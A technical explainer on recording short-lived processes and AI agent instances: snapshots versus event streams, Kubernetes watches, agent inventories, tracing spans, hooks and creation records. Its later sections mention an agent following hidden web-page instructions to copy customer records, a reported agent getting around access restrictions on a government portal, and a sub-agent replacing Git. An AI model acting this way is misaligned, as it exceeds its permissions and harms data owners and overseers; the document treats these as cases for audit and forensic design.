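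Filtering by container removes a larger share of the records as the number of containers grows. With 20 equally busy containers, keeping only one container's records would remove 95 percent of the total. Attaching a program to a single cgroup in this way requires Linux 6.0 or later. Linux audit has no filter for containers, but its rules can exclude events by user, program and other criteria. The kernel stops at the first rule that matches, so exclusions belong at the top of the list.

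A filter can also cut off lineage. Software outside a container starts the container's first process, so a recorder that watches only the container may have no record of what started that process. If an attack began elsewhere on the machine, investigators could trace it back only as far as the container.

### Missing by lifetime and missing by load

A snapshot's chance of catching a process depends on how long the process lives, while an event stream's chance depends on how busy the machine is when the process starts. The table compares a snapshot every 60 seconds with two overloaded streams, assuming that each stream drops records at random. The first stream loses 40 percent of its records, as in the worked example, and the second loses 98.9 percent, sysdig's worst result in Jiang and colleagues' main test.

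| Process lifetime | Snapshot every 60 s | Stream losing 40% | Stream losing 98.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 ms | 0.083% | 60% | 1.1% |
| 3 s | 5% | 60% | 1.1% |
| 30 s | 50% | 60% | 1.1% |
| 10 min | 100% | 60% | 1.1% |

Even the worse of the two streams is about 13 times more likely than the snapshots to record a 50-millisecond process. The snapshots are more likely than that stream to record processes that run longer than about 0.7 seconds, and more likely than the other stream to record those that run longer than 36 seconds. When the machine is quiet, a stream may lose no records, but the snapshots will still miss most short processes.

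Lost records affect lineage more than the table suggests. In the example of processes A to E, tracing D back to A requires the creation events of D, C and B. If a stream loses 40 percent of its records at random, it keeps all three only 22 percent of the time. In practice, losses cluster while the buffer is full, so when a chain of commands starts within a few milliseconds, its records are more likely to be all kept or all lost.

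A stream can also miss a long-running process, because it normally has only one chance to record the process's creation. If a service starts while the buffer is full and then runs for a year, the log may have no record of its start. Any snapshot taken during that year would list the service.

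## Starting from a snapshot and continuing with events

An event stream has no creation events for processes that were already running when the collector started. These usually include init, the login service and any web server started at boot. Almost every later process descends from them. Suppose a web server starts in March, an administrator installs a collector in April, and an intruder uses the server to launch a shell in May. The shell's creation event contains the server's PID, but the stream has no record of the server starting.

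Restarting the collector, for example to install an update, leaves another gap. The kernel documentation's sample has 114 process and thread starts a second. At that rate, a collector that is down for 30 seconds would miss about 3,400 of them. Linux audit can queue some records while no collector is listening, but the queue has limited room.

A snapshot can fill in the processes that are still running. To avoid a gap between the snapshot and the stream, the collector has to start them in the right order.

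### The merge procedure

1. Subscribe to events and hold them in a buffer.
2. Take a snapshot while the buffer fills, and copy its entries into the collector's own table of processes.
3. Apply the buffered events to the table in order of time. A creation event adds a process, an exec event updates its program, and an exit event marks it as ended.
4. Where the snapshot and a creation event describe the same process, keep one entry.
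5. Apply new events as they arrive.

Subscribing first matters because the snapshot takes time. Linux's performance tool, perf, also reads /proc before it records a whole machine, and Rogers (2020), in *[PATCH 1/5] perf bench*, notes that this may add seconds of delay. The buffer contains the creation event of any process that starts after the scan has passed its PID, and the exit event of any process that ends after the scan has read its entry.

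The collector needs more than a PID to drop duplicates safely, because the kernel may have reassigned the PID to a different process during a restart. Elastic recommends a unique identifier for each process, such as a Sysmon GUID or a hash of identifying details. On one machine, the PID and start time are enough until the next reboot. But /proc usually gives start times in hundredths of a second, while many event streams use nanoseconds, so the collector must allow for rounding.

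The duplicates may also list different parents if the real parent exited before the snapshot, as with C and D. The collector should keep the parent from the fork event.

### What goes wrong if the snapshot comes first

Suppose one collector takes a snapshot at second 0 but doesn't receive events until second 2. Another subscribes to events at second 0 and takes its snapshot at second 2. For simplicity, each snapshot is instantaneous. The last two columns show the collectors' tables at second 4.

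| Process | What happens | Snapshot first | Events first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | runs throughout | running | running |
| X | already running at 0 s, exits at 1 s | running (wrong) | ended at 1 s |
| Y | starts at 1 s and keeps running | missing | running |
| Z | Y starts it at 3 s, and it keeps running | running, parent unknown | running, parent Y |

Three processes are running at second 4, and both tables list three. Comparing only the totals would therefore not reveal that the snapshot-first table includes X, which has ended, and is missing Y, which is still running. X could stay in the table indefinitely, because its exit event came before the subscription and will not be repeated. Z's lineage stops at a PID with no entry.

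A process that started and ended between seconds 0 and 2 would be missing from the snapshot-first record, but the other collector would have recorded both its start and its end.

X ended before the snapshot, so even a collector that subscribed first has only what X's exit event contains, which may be little more than a PID and a time.

### Tools that combine the two

Elastic's *quark*, a library for tracking Linux processes, fills its table from /proc, then keeps it current with fork, exec and exit events. Events from different processor cores can arrive out of order, so quark holds them briefly and sorts them. The wait is one second when the buffer is nearly empty, falls to 100 milliseconds as the buffer approaches 90 percent full, and is zero above that. During a heavy burst, quark therefore has little or no time to put late events in order.

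Tetragon, a security monitor based on eBPF, has a setting for the location of /proc, which it reads "to consume existing PIDs".

perf once had a gap during its initial scan. Rogers (2020), in *[PATCH v3] perf record*, pointed out that new processes may start while perf is reading /proc. His patch opens a "dummy" event before the scan. The dummy event measures nothing itself, but it makes the kernel report new processes and the files they load into memory. A comment in *system wide dummy*, one of perf's test files, notes that this event is active right away.

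Velociraptor's *Linux.Events.TrackProcesses* receives exec and exit events through eBPF and takes a snapshot of all processes every 60 seconds instead of only at startup. It doesn't subscribe to fork events, so a forked process that never calls exec can enter its process table only through a snapshot.

Some tools produce start and stop events by polling for processes instead of receiving events from the kernel. According to Elastic's *Auditbeat Reference*, all the datasets in Auditbeat's system module used polling when the reference was written. A "process started" event in such a log means only that a process appeared between two polls. Like a series of snapshots, the log misses any process that starts and ends between polls, so its reliability for short-lived processes depends on how the tool makes its events.

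The same problem arises inside a single program. If someone turns on tracing for a .NET program already running, the trace has no record of the code it loaded earlier. Microsoft's *CLR ETW Providers* describes extra events that record the program's state when tracing starts and when it stops. A snapshot taken only at the end would be simpler, but it would omit anything that existed at the start and disappeared before tracing stopped.

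### Listing and watching in Kubernetes

Kubernetes clients can safely take the snapshot first because the server keeps a short history of changes. A client requests a list of pods, and the response includes a version number. The client then opens a "watch", a stream of changes, starting from that version. The server sends every change since then, even if the client took a few seconds to open the watch. The Linux kernel doesn't keep such a history of process events, so a program that subscribes late won't receive the earlier ones.

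If the connection drops, the client can resume from the last version it received. By default, though, the history covers only the past five minutes. A client that requests an older version receives a "410 Gone" error and must clear its cache, list everything again and start a new watch from the new version.

A version can expire even if the client has missed no changes. If no pod changes for 20 minutes, the last version the client received is 20 minutes old. The server can prevent this expiry by sending "bookmarks", which contain a current version number and no change, but clients cannot rely on receiving them.

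A client that loses its connection can list the pods again to recover the current state, but the new list doesn't show what happened in the gap. If the client disconnects at 12:00 and lists again at 12:20, a pod that ran from 12:05 to 12:06 appears in neither the original list nor the new one.

Pods in the old list but not the new one must have ended, although the client missed the events. The Go client library marks such a pod "DeletedFinalStateUnknown" because the client's last copy of it may be out of date (pkg.go.dev, *cache*, 2025). The client also can't tell when the pod ended. If a pod named worker-1 ended and another with the same name replaced it, both lists contain worker-1, and the client can tell the two pods apart only by their unique IDs.

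Ugedal describes a bug in which old events corrupted a new list. A client received a creation event for a pod but had not yet processed it when the connection dropped. When the client listed the pods again, the pod was gone. It wasn't in the client's cache either, so the client found nothing to delete. The client then processed the waiting creation event and added a pod that no longer existed. Ugedal's patch makes the client add a deletion event when it replaces the old data.

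The merge procedure for processes has the same weakness if the stream breaks. Applying a buffered creation event is safe as long as the exit event will follow it. If the collector loses its subscription first, it needs a new snapshot and must not let older events override that snapshot.

Newer versions of Kubernetes can send the list as part of the watch. The stream begins with an "ADDED" event for each existing pod, followed by a bookmark that marks the end of the list. This simplifies the client, but an investigator who read every ADDED event as a new pod would conclude that all the pods had started when the client connected. Each pod's creation timestamp gives the actual time. According to Elastic's *QUARK-MON(8)*, quark's test program also begins with a snapshot of existing processes unless the user turns it off.

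### How to find gaps

A collector can detect lost events if the source numbers them consecutively, since receiving 41, 42 and 45 means two are missing. This works only if the source assigns the numbers before the point where the loss occurs. Linux audit checks for room in its queue before it numbers an event, so an event it drops entirely at that point leaves no gap. Kubernetes version numbers always increase, but a gap doesn't necessarily mean the client missed a change, because changes to other objects use numbers too. In the documentation's example, the next change after 10245 is 10596, and the client has missed nothing.

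Counters of lost records can also show where a loss occurred. Tetragon has separate counters for events that the kernel failed to send, events lost in Tetragon's own queue, and events dropped because a listener's buffer was full. Falco, another security monitor, counts the processes it could not add to its table because the table was full, a loss that occurs after the event has arrived. None of these counters covers a period when the collector was not running.

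Comparing the table with a new snapshot can reveal losses that the counters missed. Some differences are due only to timing. For example, quark can hold an event for up to a second, so a process that has just started may appear in the snapshot before it appears in the table. The collector should ignore very recent changes and check whether a difference remains at the next snapshot.

If a process is in the snapshot but not in the table, the stream probably lost its creation event. The process's start time helps confirm this. If it started before the collector did, the collector could not have received the event. If it started during a restart, the restart is the likely cause, and if it started during a burst, the buffer may have been full. A stream that records only exec calls will also lack forked processes that never call exec.

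If a process is in the table but not in the snapshot, the stream probably lost its exit event. But the snapshot could also be incomplete. In a bug report on GitHub, a process ended while Cloudbeat, a tool that checks security settings, was reading /proc. The missing file caused an error, and Cloudbeat published 4 events instead of 15. The next scan was normal. A collector that relied on the incomplete list would have removed running processes from its table.

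The other possibility is that someone has hidden the process. If it is missing from several listings in a row but the stream still contains new events from it, such as file opens, an investigator should suspect malware that hides itself from /proc.

The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how many creation events the stream is losing. Suppose a snapshot lists 50 processes that started since the previous snapshot, and the stream has no creation event for 10 of them. If losses were random, the stream would be losing about 20 percent of all such events, including those of short-lived processes that no snapshot caught. The loss among short-lived processes is probably higher, because they tend to start in the bursts that fill the buffer.

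Kubernetes clients can "resync" at intervals, but a message on the kubernetes-sig-api-machinery mailing list explains that this only replays the client's own cache, whereas listing again fetches the data from the server. A resync therefore doesn't compare the cache with the server and can't reveal a pod the client has missed. The message's author could think of only one recent bug that involved missed events, and wrote that resyncs mostly make up for faults in the client's own code.

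### What snapshots do better

A snapshot is the most direct way to find out what is running now. Falco's documentation warns that a history of every process start is "not equivalent to the current process tree". To derive the current list from events, an investigator would need a complete earlier list and every start and exit since then. If one exit event were lost, the derived list would still include that process years after it ended.

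Regular snapshots shorten that work. Auditbeat saves the full list of processes every 12 hours by default, according to Elastic's *System process dataset*. To work out what was running at 15:00, an investigator could start from a list saved at 12:00 and apply the next three hours of events. Any error from before 12:00 would not affect the result.

Snapshots also add long-lived processes that the stream missed. Velociraptor's listing would add them within about a minute. With a snapshot every 12 hours, a service could be missing from the table for half a day, but once a snapshot added it, its entry would still show when it started.

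This protection adds little overhead. If each listing takes about 10 milliseconds, a machine with 300 processes would spend less than 0.02 percent of one processor's time on a snapshot each minute. The snapshots would contain 18,000 entries an hour, compared with as many as 410,000 creation events at the sample machine's rate. Because the stream catches the short-lived processes, snapshots need only be frequent enough to limit how long an error can stay in the table.

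## How long AI agent instances live and what periodic inventories miss

A periodic inventory of AI agents is a kind of snapshot, so how much it misses depends on how long each agent instance lives.

An agent instance is one run of an agent, with its own task and its own context (the text the model works from). In an agent swarm, an orchestrator (a lead agent or the software it acts through) starts other instances, which most developers call sub-agents, and collects their results. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models act as orchestrators, points out that the set of sub-agents is not fixed before the run. The orchestrator chooses a role, model, tools and prompt each time it starts one.

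### How many instances a task starts

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI set a maximum of 100 sub-agents for Kimi K2.5, a model from January 2026, according to its *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*. For Kimi K2.6, which followed in April, the company's *Agent Swarm* gives a maximum of 300 at once and more than 4,000 tool calls per task. A tool call is a model's request to run a command, open a file or search the web. In one of the company's examples, a single request to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches led to 300 sub-agents.

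Those figures are a vendor's maximums, and ordinary tasks start far fewer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, gave 354 programming tasks to OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code. With sub-agents allowed, the average run created about seven on easy tasks and 16 on hard ones. The numbers were much higher on the hard tasks in LoopsBench, a benchmark of long software projects:

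| Agent | Sub-agents created per task | Most alive at once | Largest share one snapshot could include |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 4 | 2 | 62% |
| Claude Code | 134 | 25 | 19% |
| Kimi Code | 67 | 37 | 56% |

Claude Code started its sub-agents in successive batches, so even a snapshot at the busiest moment would have missed four out of five of them. Kimi Code tended to launch its sub-agents in one large batch.

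*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run here, an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent had its own virtual machine because a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents.

### How long an instance runs

The best data on everyday use comes from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers, mostly doing research programming. A session is a whole conversation, a request is one task the developer sets within it, and each request may involve many tool calls. Sessions, requests and tool calls differ enormously in duration, so an agent's measured lifetime depends on which of them an inventory counts.

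The last column below applies the capture formula from earlier, L/T, with one scan an hour.

| What runs | Duration | Chance of appearing in an hourly scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool call, median | 0.3 s | 0.008% |
| Coding request, median | 38 s | 1.1% |
| Coding request, 90th percentile | 6.4 min | 11% |
| Coding session, median | 5.1 min | 8.5% |
| Coding session, 90th percentile | 5.9 h | 100% |

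One session in a hundred stayed open for more than 206 hours. Across all sessions, agents spent 92 percent of the time idle, waiting for the developer. An hourly scan of open sessions is more likely to catch long sessions than short ones (length bias), so it would list many idle agents and few of the short sessions that make up half the total.

Other measurements of active work are close to the 38-second median. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an Anthropic study, gives a median of about 45 seconds per turn in Claude Code. That median stayed fairly stable, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase in the longest turns does little to improve a periodic inventory's chance of catching a typical one.

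*KARL* (2026) reports 2,700 runs of document-search agents using GPT-5.2 on six sets of tasks. Runs took 98 seconds on average, but the averages for the six sets varied widely, with a median of about 50 seconds.

None of these figures separates out sub-agents, and there seems to be no published distribution of sub-agent lifetimes. Zhu and colleagues report only that a call that starts a sub-agent can take minutes. Li and colleagues had the start and end time of every sub-agent in their tests, but they analysed counts and overlaps rather than lifetimes. They have released the event records, so someone could calculate the distribution for those three tools.

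In one documented run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. At 17.5 minutes it started 20 sub-agents within 11 seconds. Two finished after about five and nine minutes, and the deadline cut off the other 18 after about 22 minutes. An hourly scan would have had an 8 percent chance of listing all 20 and a more than 60 percent chance of listing none.

The published counts also give a rough upper limit on the average lifetime of a sub-agent. As with processes, the average number alive is the start rate multiplied by the average lifetime, and it can't exceed the peak. Claude Code's runs on LoopsBench lasted 92 minutes on average. If the hard tasks took about that long, 134 sub-agents with a peak of 25 alive at once lived at most 17 minutes on average. The true average is probably lower, because a run is not at its peak the whole time. The same calculation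 for Kimi Code gives a limit of 31 minutes.

Moonshot's figures suggest shorter lives. If 300 sub-agents share 4,000 tool calls, each makes about 13. In Zhu and colleagues' data, a step (one model response plus any tools it calls) takes a median of about five seconds and an average of about 28. Thirteen steps would take between one and six minutes. This estimate applies timings from coding to searches, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

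Some instances run for hours. The 1,000-agent experiment took 28.7 hours, and the lead received reminders throughout to keep going. That figure is only an upper limit on how long each helper ran. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), a physics study, swarms of 7 to 50 agents worked for between 1.0 and 8.4 hours. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), coding runs on three hard tasks lasted up to 20 hours of agent time. An hourly scan would find any instance that lasted through one of these campaigns.

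How long an agent instance lives depends partly on how agents use each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) distinguishes agents that treat other agents as tool calls, sending a prompt and getting back a result, from agents that interact as long-lived peers. Agents already work together efficiently in the first way but struggle with the second. Short-lived sub-agents are therefore likely to remain common for now, although nobody has measured what share of all instances they make up.

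### How organisations list their agents

Organisations can list their agents using a registry, an identity directory or discovery scans. Products often combine these, but an entry means something different in each.

| List | What an entry describes | How it gets there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent registry | An agent's definition, such as its name, purpose, owner, model and tools | A developer, or the platform that hosts the agent, registers it |
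| Identity directory | An account that an agent uses to log in, with its permissions | An administrator or a platform creates the account |
| Discovery scan | Agent software on a computer or in a cloud account, sometimes including what is running | A scanner finds it |

A registry or directory normally has one entry per definition or account, however many instances use it. The entry remains after an instance ends, so short instance lifetimes don't affect it. But a registry or directory omits any agent that nobody registered.

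Discovery scans can find agents that a registry leaves out. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that a Fortune 500 company turned on agent discovery in August 2026 and found 18,000 agents active on its endpoints (laptops and other computers), although it had approved only 300. A registry of the approved agents would have left out more than 98 percent of those found. The case comes from the security firm CrowdStrike, whose president used it to introduce a product that finds such agents, so the company may not be typical.

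All 18,000 appeared on the first day. That would be expected if most were installed programs such as Claude Code or Cursor, which can stay on a laptop for months, but surprising if most were instances lasting a few seconds. The count is therefore probably a poor guide to how many sub-agents those programs start.

A scanner that lists processes may not be able to count sub-agents, because an agent instance doesn't need its own process. If a program runs 25 sub-agents in one process, the process table has only one entry for them. But in the 1,000-agent experiment, each agent had a separate virtual machine, so a list of virtual machines would have nearly matched a list of agents.

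### Three hundred instances under an hourly scan

Suppose an orchestrator starts 300 instances that live for 20 seconds each, and a scanner lists all running instances once an hour. Twenty seconds is short but realistic, since it allows about four steps of median duration in Zhu and colleagues' data. Assume the scan is instantaneous and recognises every instance, which is generous to the scanner.

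Each instance has a 20/3,600, or 0.56 percent, chance of being alive when the scan runs. Multiplying by 300 gives an expected 1.7 instances in the list. That average is the same however the orchestrator schedules the work, but the likely result of any one scan is not:

| How the 300 instances run | Chance that a scan catches any | Number caught if so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at the same time | 0.56% | 300 |
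| Ten waves of 30, back to back | 5.6% | 30 |
| At unrelated random times within an hour | 81% | 2 on average |
| One after another, for 100 minutes | 100% | 1 or 2 |

The first row most closely matches how Kimi Code launches a batch. The inventory would miss the swarm entirely more than 99 percent of the time. In the other 0.56 percent of cases, it would list all 300, but nothing in the previous or next scan would explain them.

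An analyst who knew that instances lived for 20 seconds could try to correct for the missing ones by multiplying the number caught by 180. Averaging the results over many scans gives a usable estimate if instances start at random times. With the simultaneous batch, the result is zero for nearly every scan and 54,000 for the rare scan that catches the batch.

Repeating the task improves the odds slowly. If the company ran the same batch once every working day, at a random time, hourly scans would have about a 75 percent chance of catching at least one run in a year. That year would include 250 runs and 75,000 instances, but the scans would most likely catch only one or two of the runs, which someone could easily take for isolated incidents.

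Scanning every 20 seconds would catch every instance but take 180 scans an hour. Scanning once a minute would catch the simultaneous batch a third of the time. If each instance ran on its own machine, staggering the scans at random over the hour would raise the chance of catching at least one to 81 percent (third row).

### When a list of definitions is enough

For some purposes, missing all 300 instances does no harm. Many organisations carry out access reviews, in which a manager periodically checks which permissions each account has and whether it still needs them. If all 300 instances log in with one account that can read the customer database, the reviewer only has to decide whether that account should keep its access. A list of the expired instances would repeat the same permissions 300 times. Removing the permission from the account also removes it from every instance that uses the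 account later.

The details that matter in such a review last much longer than any instance. An agent definition that exists for three months will appear in an hourly, daily or monthly scan, and its owner will usually still be available to answer questions. A company that has found 18,000 agents where it expected 300 would probably benefit more from identifying their owners than from counting their sub-agents.

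This argument holds as long as a sub-agent can't do more than the listed account allows. Gao and colleagues describe orchestrators that choose each sub-agent's tools during the run, so a sub-agent's combination of tools may not match any registry entry. If every tool works through the orchestrator's own account, reviewing that account still shows the most any sub-agent can do. But the review is incomplete if the orchestrator can create new accounts or pass on passwords it has found.

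An agent's definition also may not match what an instance is doing. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, the software changes a sub-agent's role, tools and instructions with each assignment, so the same instance can browse the web and then review other agents' work. The instance lives long enough for a scan to find it, but an inventory entry that lists it as a "browsing agent" may be out of date by the next task.

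### Which instance acted

After an incident, an investigator needs to know which instance was responsible. Suppose one of the 300 instances opens a web page containing hidden instructions, follows them, and copies customer records to an outside address. The database log records the time and the account name, but all 300 instances used that account during the same 20 seconds, so the entry could have come from any of them.

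The registry lists the agent's owner and purpose, and the directory confirms that the account had permission to read the records. Neither identifies the instance or the page it opened. Even a scan that happened to catch all 300 instances would leave the investigator with 300 candidates. To identify the right one, the investigator needs a record that links the database query to one instance, and that instance to the prompt and the parent that started it.

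Attributing an action to the orchestrator by default would often be wrong. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) tested a design in which a planner delegates work to a sub-agent, and the sub-agent made 68.8 percent of all tool calls. Each delegation appears as a single call in the planner's own list of actions, regardless of what the sub-agent did.

Li and colleagues came across a harmless version of the problem. During one Claude Code run, a sub-agent replaced the machine's copy of Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Later tests that called Git used the altered version without any sign of the change. In another case, two sub-agents kept deleting and recreating the same temporary folder, and one continued working with the other's files. In both cases, an inventory would have contained the same entry, an approved copy of Claude Code with a known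 owner. Li and colleagues could tell the sub-agents apart because they had kept the complete record of each one's actions.

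## Recording the start, work and end of short-lived agents

In the example of the copied customer records, the investigator has 300 candidates because nothing recorded each instance as it started. The kernel cannot make that record when an instance has no process of its own. A program can start a sub-agent by sending a prompt to a model, and the kernel handles that request like any other network traffic.

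The company that runs the model receives every request, but a request normally identifies the account, not the instance. Only the software that starts the instance has its parent, task and exact start time together, so that software has to emit the creation event. Unlike the kernel, it may fail to do so because of a bug or because nobody wrote the code for it.

### Agent spans

One way to emit the event is distributed tracing, which developers use to follow a request through several programs. Each operation produces a span, a record with a start time, an end time and the ID of its parent span. The spans from one request share a trace ID and make up a trace. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for spans and supplies libraries that create them.

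OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. According to the database company Greptime (2026), the "create agent" span typically applies to remote services such as Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a developer sets up an agent on the provider's servers. Such a span is closer to a new entry in a registry than to a record of an instance starting. The start time of an "invoke agent" span records when an instance starts. Since version 1.41, the conventions have included two kinds of "invoke agent" span, a client span for calls to an agent running elsewhere and an internal span for an agent running inside the same program.

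OpenTelemetry still marks these conventions as "Development", so their names and fields can change. According to OpenObserve, a monitoring company, the conventions for ordinary chat requests are mature, while those for agents change more often. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose tools follow version 1.36 or earlier not to switch to newer conventions by default. Two programs in one swarm may therefore record the same operation under different names, and a search for one name could miss operations recorded under the other.

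### Start and stop hooks

Some coding agents let users attach hooks, commands that run at set points in the agent's work. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes two for sub-agents in Claude Code. SubagentStart runs when a sub-agent starts and receives the session's ID, the sub-agent's own ID and its type. SubagentStop runs when the sub-agent finishes responding and also receives the sub-agent's last message and the location of its transcript. Anthropic offers the same hooks in its toolkit for building agents.

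The numbers of starts and stops in the log often won't match the number of sub-agents. Claude Code runs the start hook again whenever it resumes a sub-agent, and it also runs the stop hook for internal agents, such as those that suggest prompts. Suppose a session has ten sub-agents, two of which resume once, and three internal agents. The log would contain 12 starts and 15 stops. Counting the distinct IDs among the starts gives ten. A stop may not be final, because a stop hook can make the sub-agent continue.

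The documented start event includes the session but not the parent agent within it. If one sub-agent starts another, the parent's ID is in the event for the tool call that launched the new sub-agent. The collector has to match the two events, and matching them by time would be unreliable in a burst like Kimi Code's 20 starts in 11 seconds.

An administrator can install hooks that users cannot turn off. But hooks in a user's own settings on a laptop do not run in Anthropic's cloud sessions, so a company that relied on these hooks would have no record of the sub-agents started in those sessions.

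Cursor, another coding tool, has similar hooks. In a forum post titled *subagentStop never fires for background subagents*, a user building a session recorder reported that background sub-agents produced a start event but no events after it. A collector that relied only on these events would list every background sub-agent as still running, even after it had finished.

### How a brief instance vanishes from a trace

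A span contains the start time of an operation, but the tracing library normally exports it only when the operation ends, just as a process accounting record is written only when the process exits. If an instance works for two hours, its own span is not stored until the two hours are over, and if it dies midway, that span may never be stored.

OpenTelemetry's standard batch exporter holds even finished spans before sending them, by default every five seconds, or sooner if 512 have accumulated. Suppose an orchestrator starts a sub-agent, the searcher, in its own container, and the searcher then starts another, the reader, in a second container.

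| Time | What happens | Spans in storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | The searcher starts and opens its span | none |
| 1.8 s | Its first model call ends, and that span joins the batch | none |
| 2.3 s | Its web search ends, and that span joins the batch | none |
| 3 s | It starts the reader and passes on its span ID | none |
| 4 s | It runs out of memory, and the kernel kills it | none |
| 5 s | Its first batch was due | none |
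| 9 s | The reader finishes and sends its spans before exiting | the reader's, with the searcher's span ID as parent |

The searcher made a model call, ran a search and started another agent, the reader, but none of the searcher's spans survive. The reader's span has the same trace ID as the rest of the task, so an investigator can tell which task the reader belonged to and that something started it, but not what started it.

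The orchestrator may have recorded its own client span for the call to the searcher. That span ends when the call fails, so the trace then contains the searcher's start time and an error. The trace still doesn't connect the searcher to the reader, because the reader's parent ID refers to a span that no longer exists. The connection is easy to guess after one failed call, but it wouldn't be if 30 sub-agents had failed at once.

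Running a sub-agent inside the orchestrator's process is safer in one way, because the process can still close and export the span if the sub-agent fails. But if the kernel kills the whole process, the open spans of every sub-agent in it disappear. Claude Code could lose 25 at once on the hardest tasks. The exporter's queue can also overflow, as kernel buffers do.

### Ways to keep the record

A program can export a short record when a span opens, as well as the full span when it closes. This takes little programming in OpenTelemetry because its libraries can run custom code at the start of a span. If the developer limits this to agent spans, it adds one record per agent instance. The storage system may need changes, because most trace stores are built to receive one complete record for each span. The program also has to send the start record immediately instead of adding it to a batch, because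 the record can be lost if the process ends before the batch is sent.

Another remedy is to flush the exporter before the program exits, which sends all waiting spans. This normally adds one round trip to the collector. If the collector is unreachable, the program waits until the attempt times out, which could take longer than a brief instance's entire job. Flushing works for orderly exits and for kill signals that a program can catch. It doesn't help when the kernel kills a program that has run out of memory, because the program gets no chance to flush.

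A collector on the same machine can receive each span as soon as it ends and do the batching itself. It keeps running after the instance ends if it is outside the instance's container. However, it uses memory, needs maintenance, and can lose records if one busy agent overloads it. In Anthropic's 1,000-agent experiment, each agent had its own virtual machine, so a local collector would have disappeared along with the machine.

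| Remedy | Process exits normally before the batch is due | Kernel kills the process midway | Whole machine is lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate start record | start survives | start survives | start survives |
| Flush before exit | everything survives | unsent spans lost | unsent spans lost |
| Local collector | everything survives | finished spans survive, open ones are lost | anything not yet forwarded is lost |

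Only the start record covers all three cases, but it contains the least information. A system that needs to show both that an instance existed and what it did must combine the start record with one of the other records.

### What sampling removes

Many companies keep only a sample of their traces, because storing all of them is expensive. With head sampling, the software decides at the start of a trace whether to keep it. At a rate of 1 percent, 99 percent of traces are never stored, whether their instances run for a second or a day.

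At that rate, the sample is more likely than an hourly scan to include an instance that lives for less than 36 seconds, and less likely to include one that lives longer.

All the instances in a trace normally share one sampling decision. For the 300-instance batch, the sample contains either all 300 or none, and in 99 runs out of 100 it contains none. If each instance were sampled independently, the sample would contain about three instances from every run, but most lineage would be lost, because the chance of keeping an instance, its parent and its grandparent would be one in a million.

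With tail sampling, a collector waits until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it. It can keep every trace that contains an error and discard most of the rest, but it must hold every trace in memory while the work continues. Moonshot AI reports up to 4,000 tool calls for a swarm of 300 agents. If each call comes with 20 KB of prompts and results, one trace takes about 80 MB, and 100 swarms running at once take about 8 GB. OpenTelemetry's tail sampler waits 30 seconds by default after a trace's first span arrives. A swarm that works for 20 minutes needs a much longer setting, or the sampler will decide before most of the work has happened.

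A longer wait doesn't help if nobody knows by the end of it that the trace matters. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that was researching government spending on medicines. On 18 June, it got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, received notice on 10 September, 84 days later. No tail sampler could hold traces that long. A rule to keep every trace with a refused request might have saved this one, but someone would have had to write the rule in advance.

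### Sampling only the content

Creation and exit records are small, so a company could keep all of them and sample only the prompts, model responses and tool results. The table applies this to the swarm of 300 that copied the customer records, assuming 500 bytes per record and, as before, 4,000 tool calls with 20 kilobytes of content each.

| What the log keeps | Size | Identifies the instance that ran the query? | Identifies the web page with the hidden instructions? |
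| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 82 MB | yes | yes |
| 1% of traces | 0.8 MB on average | in 1% of runs | in 1% of runs |
| All creation and exit records | 0.3 MB | no | no |
| All creation, exit and tool-call records, plus 1% of content | 3.1 MB | yes | the address, but usually not the text |

Creation and exit records alone would show that 300 instances existed and who started them. Adding a short record of each tool call, with the instance's ID, the time and the target, narrows the 300 to one. Together, these records take about 4 percent of the space of a full recording.

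Losing the page's text matters because an attacker can change or remove the page before anyone investigates. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes recording a hash of each tool's output instead of the output itself. Investigators can use the hash to confirm that a copy found elsewhere is genuine, but they can't recreate the page from it.

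The share of content to keep can depend on the agent. Goli argues that an agent that summarises public documents needs less recording than one that can move money or change records. Storing 80 MB per run may be reasonable for the second kind.

### Storing the creation record first

None of these measures guarantees a creation record, since an instance can act before its record reaches storage. The orchestrator can close that gap by storing the record first:

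1. The orchestrator gives the new instance an ID and sends its creation record to a log service on another machine.
2. The log service stores the record and returns a receipt.
3. The orchestrator shows the receipt to the service that issues credentials, such as database passwords or access tokens.
4. The credential service issues credentials for that instance alone, and the orchestrator starts it.
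5. When the instance ends, the orchestrator sends an exit record and cancels the credentials.

Databases use the same order in write-ahead logging, where they record a change before making it. The receipt in step 3 guards against bugs in the orchestrator. If the orchestrator skips the record, the instance has no credentials and can do little harm.

The creation record needs only a few fields:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
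| --- | --- | --- |
| Instance | agent-7f3a | Identifies one run. The orchestrator never reuses it, unlike a PID. |
| Parent | agent-02c9 | Links the instance to the one that requested it. |
| Task | task-88, with a hash of the prompt | Shows the purpose without storing the full text. |
| Model | name and exact version | Helps find other instances with the same fault. |
| Start time | 14:02:07.310 | Puts the instance in order with other events. |
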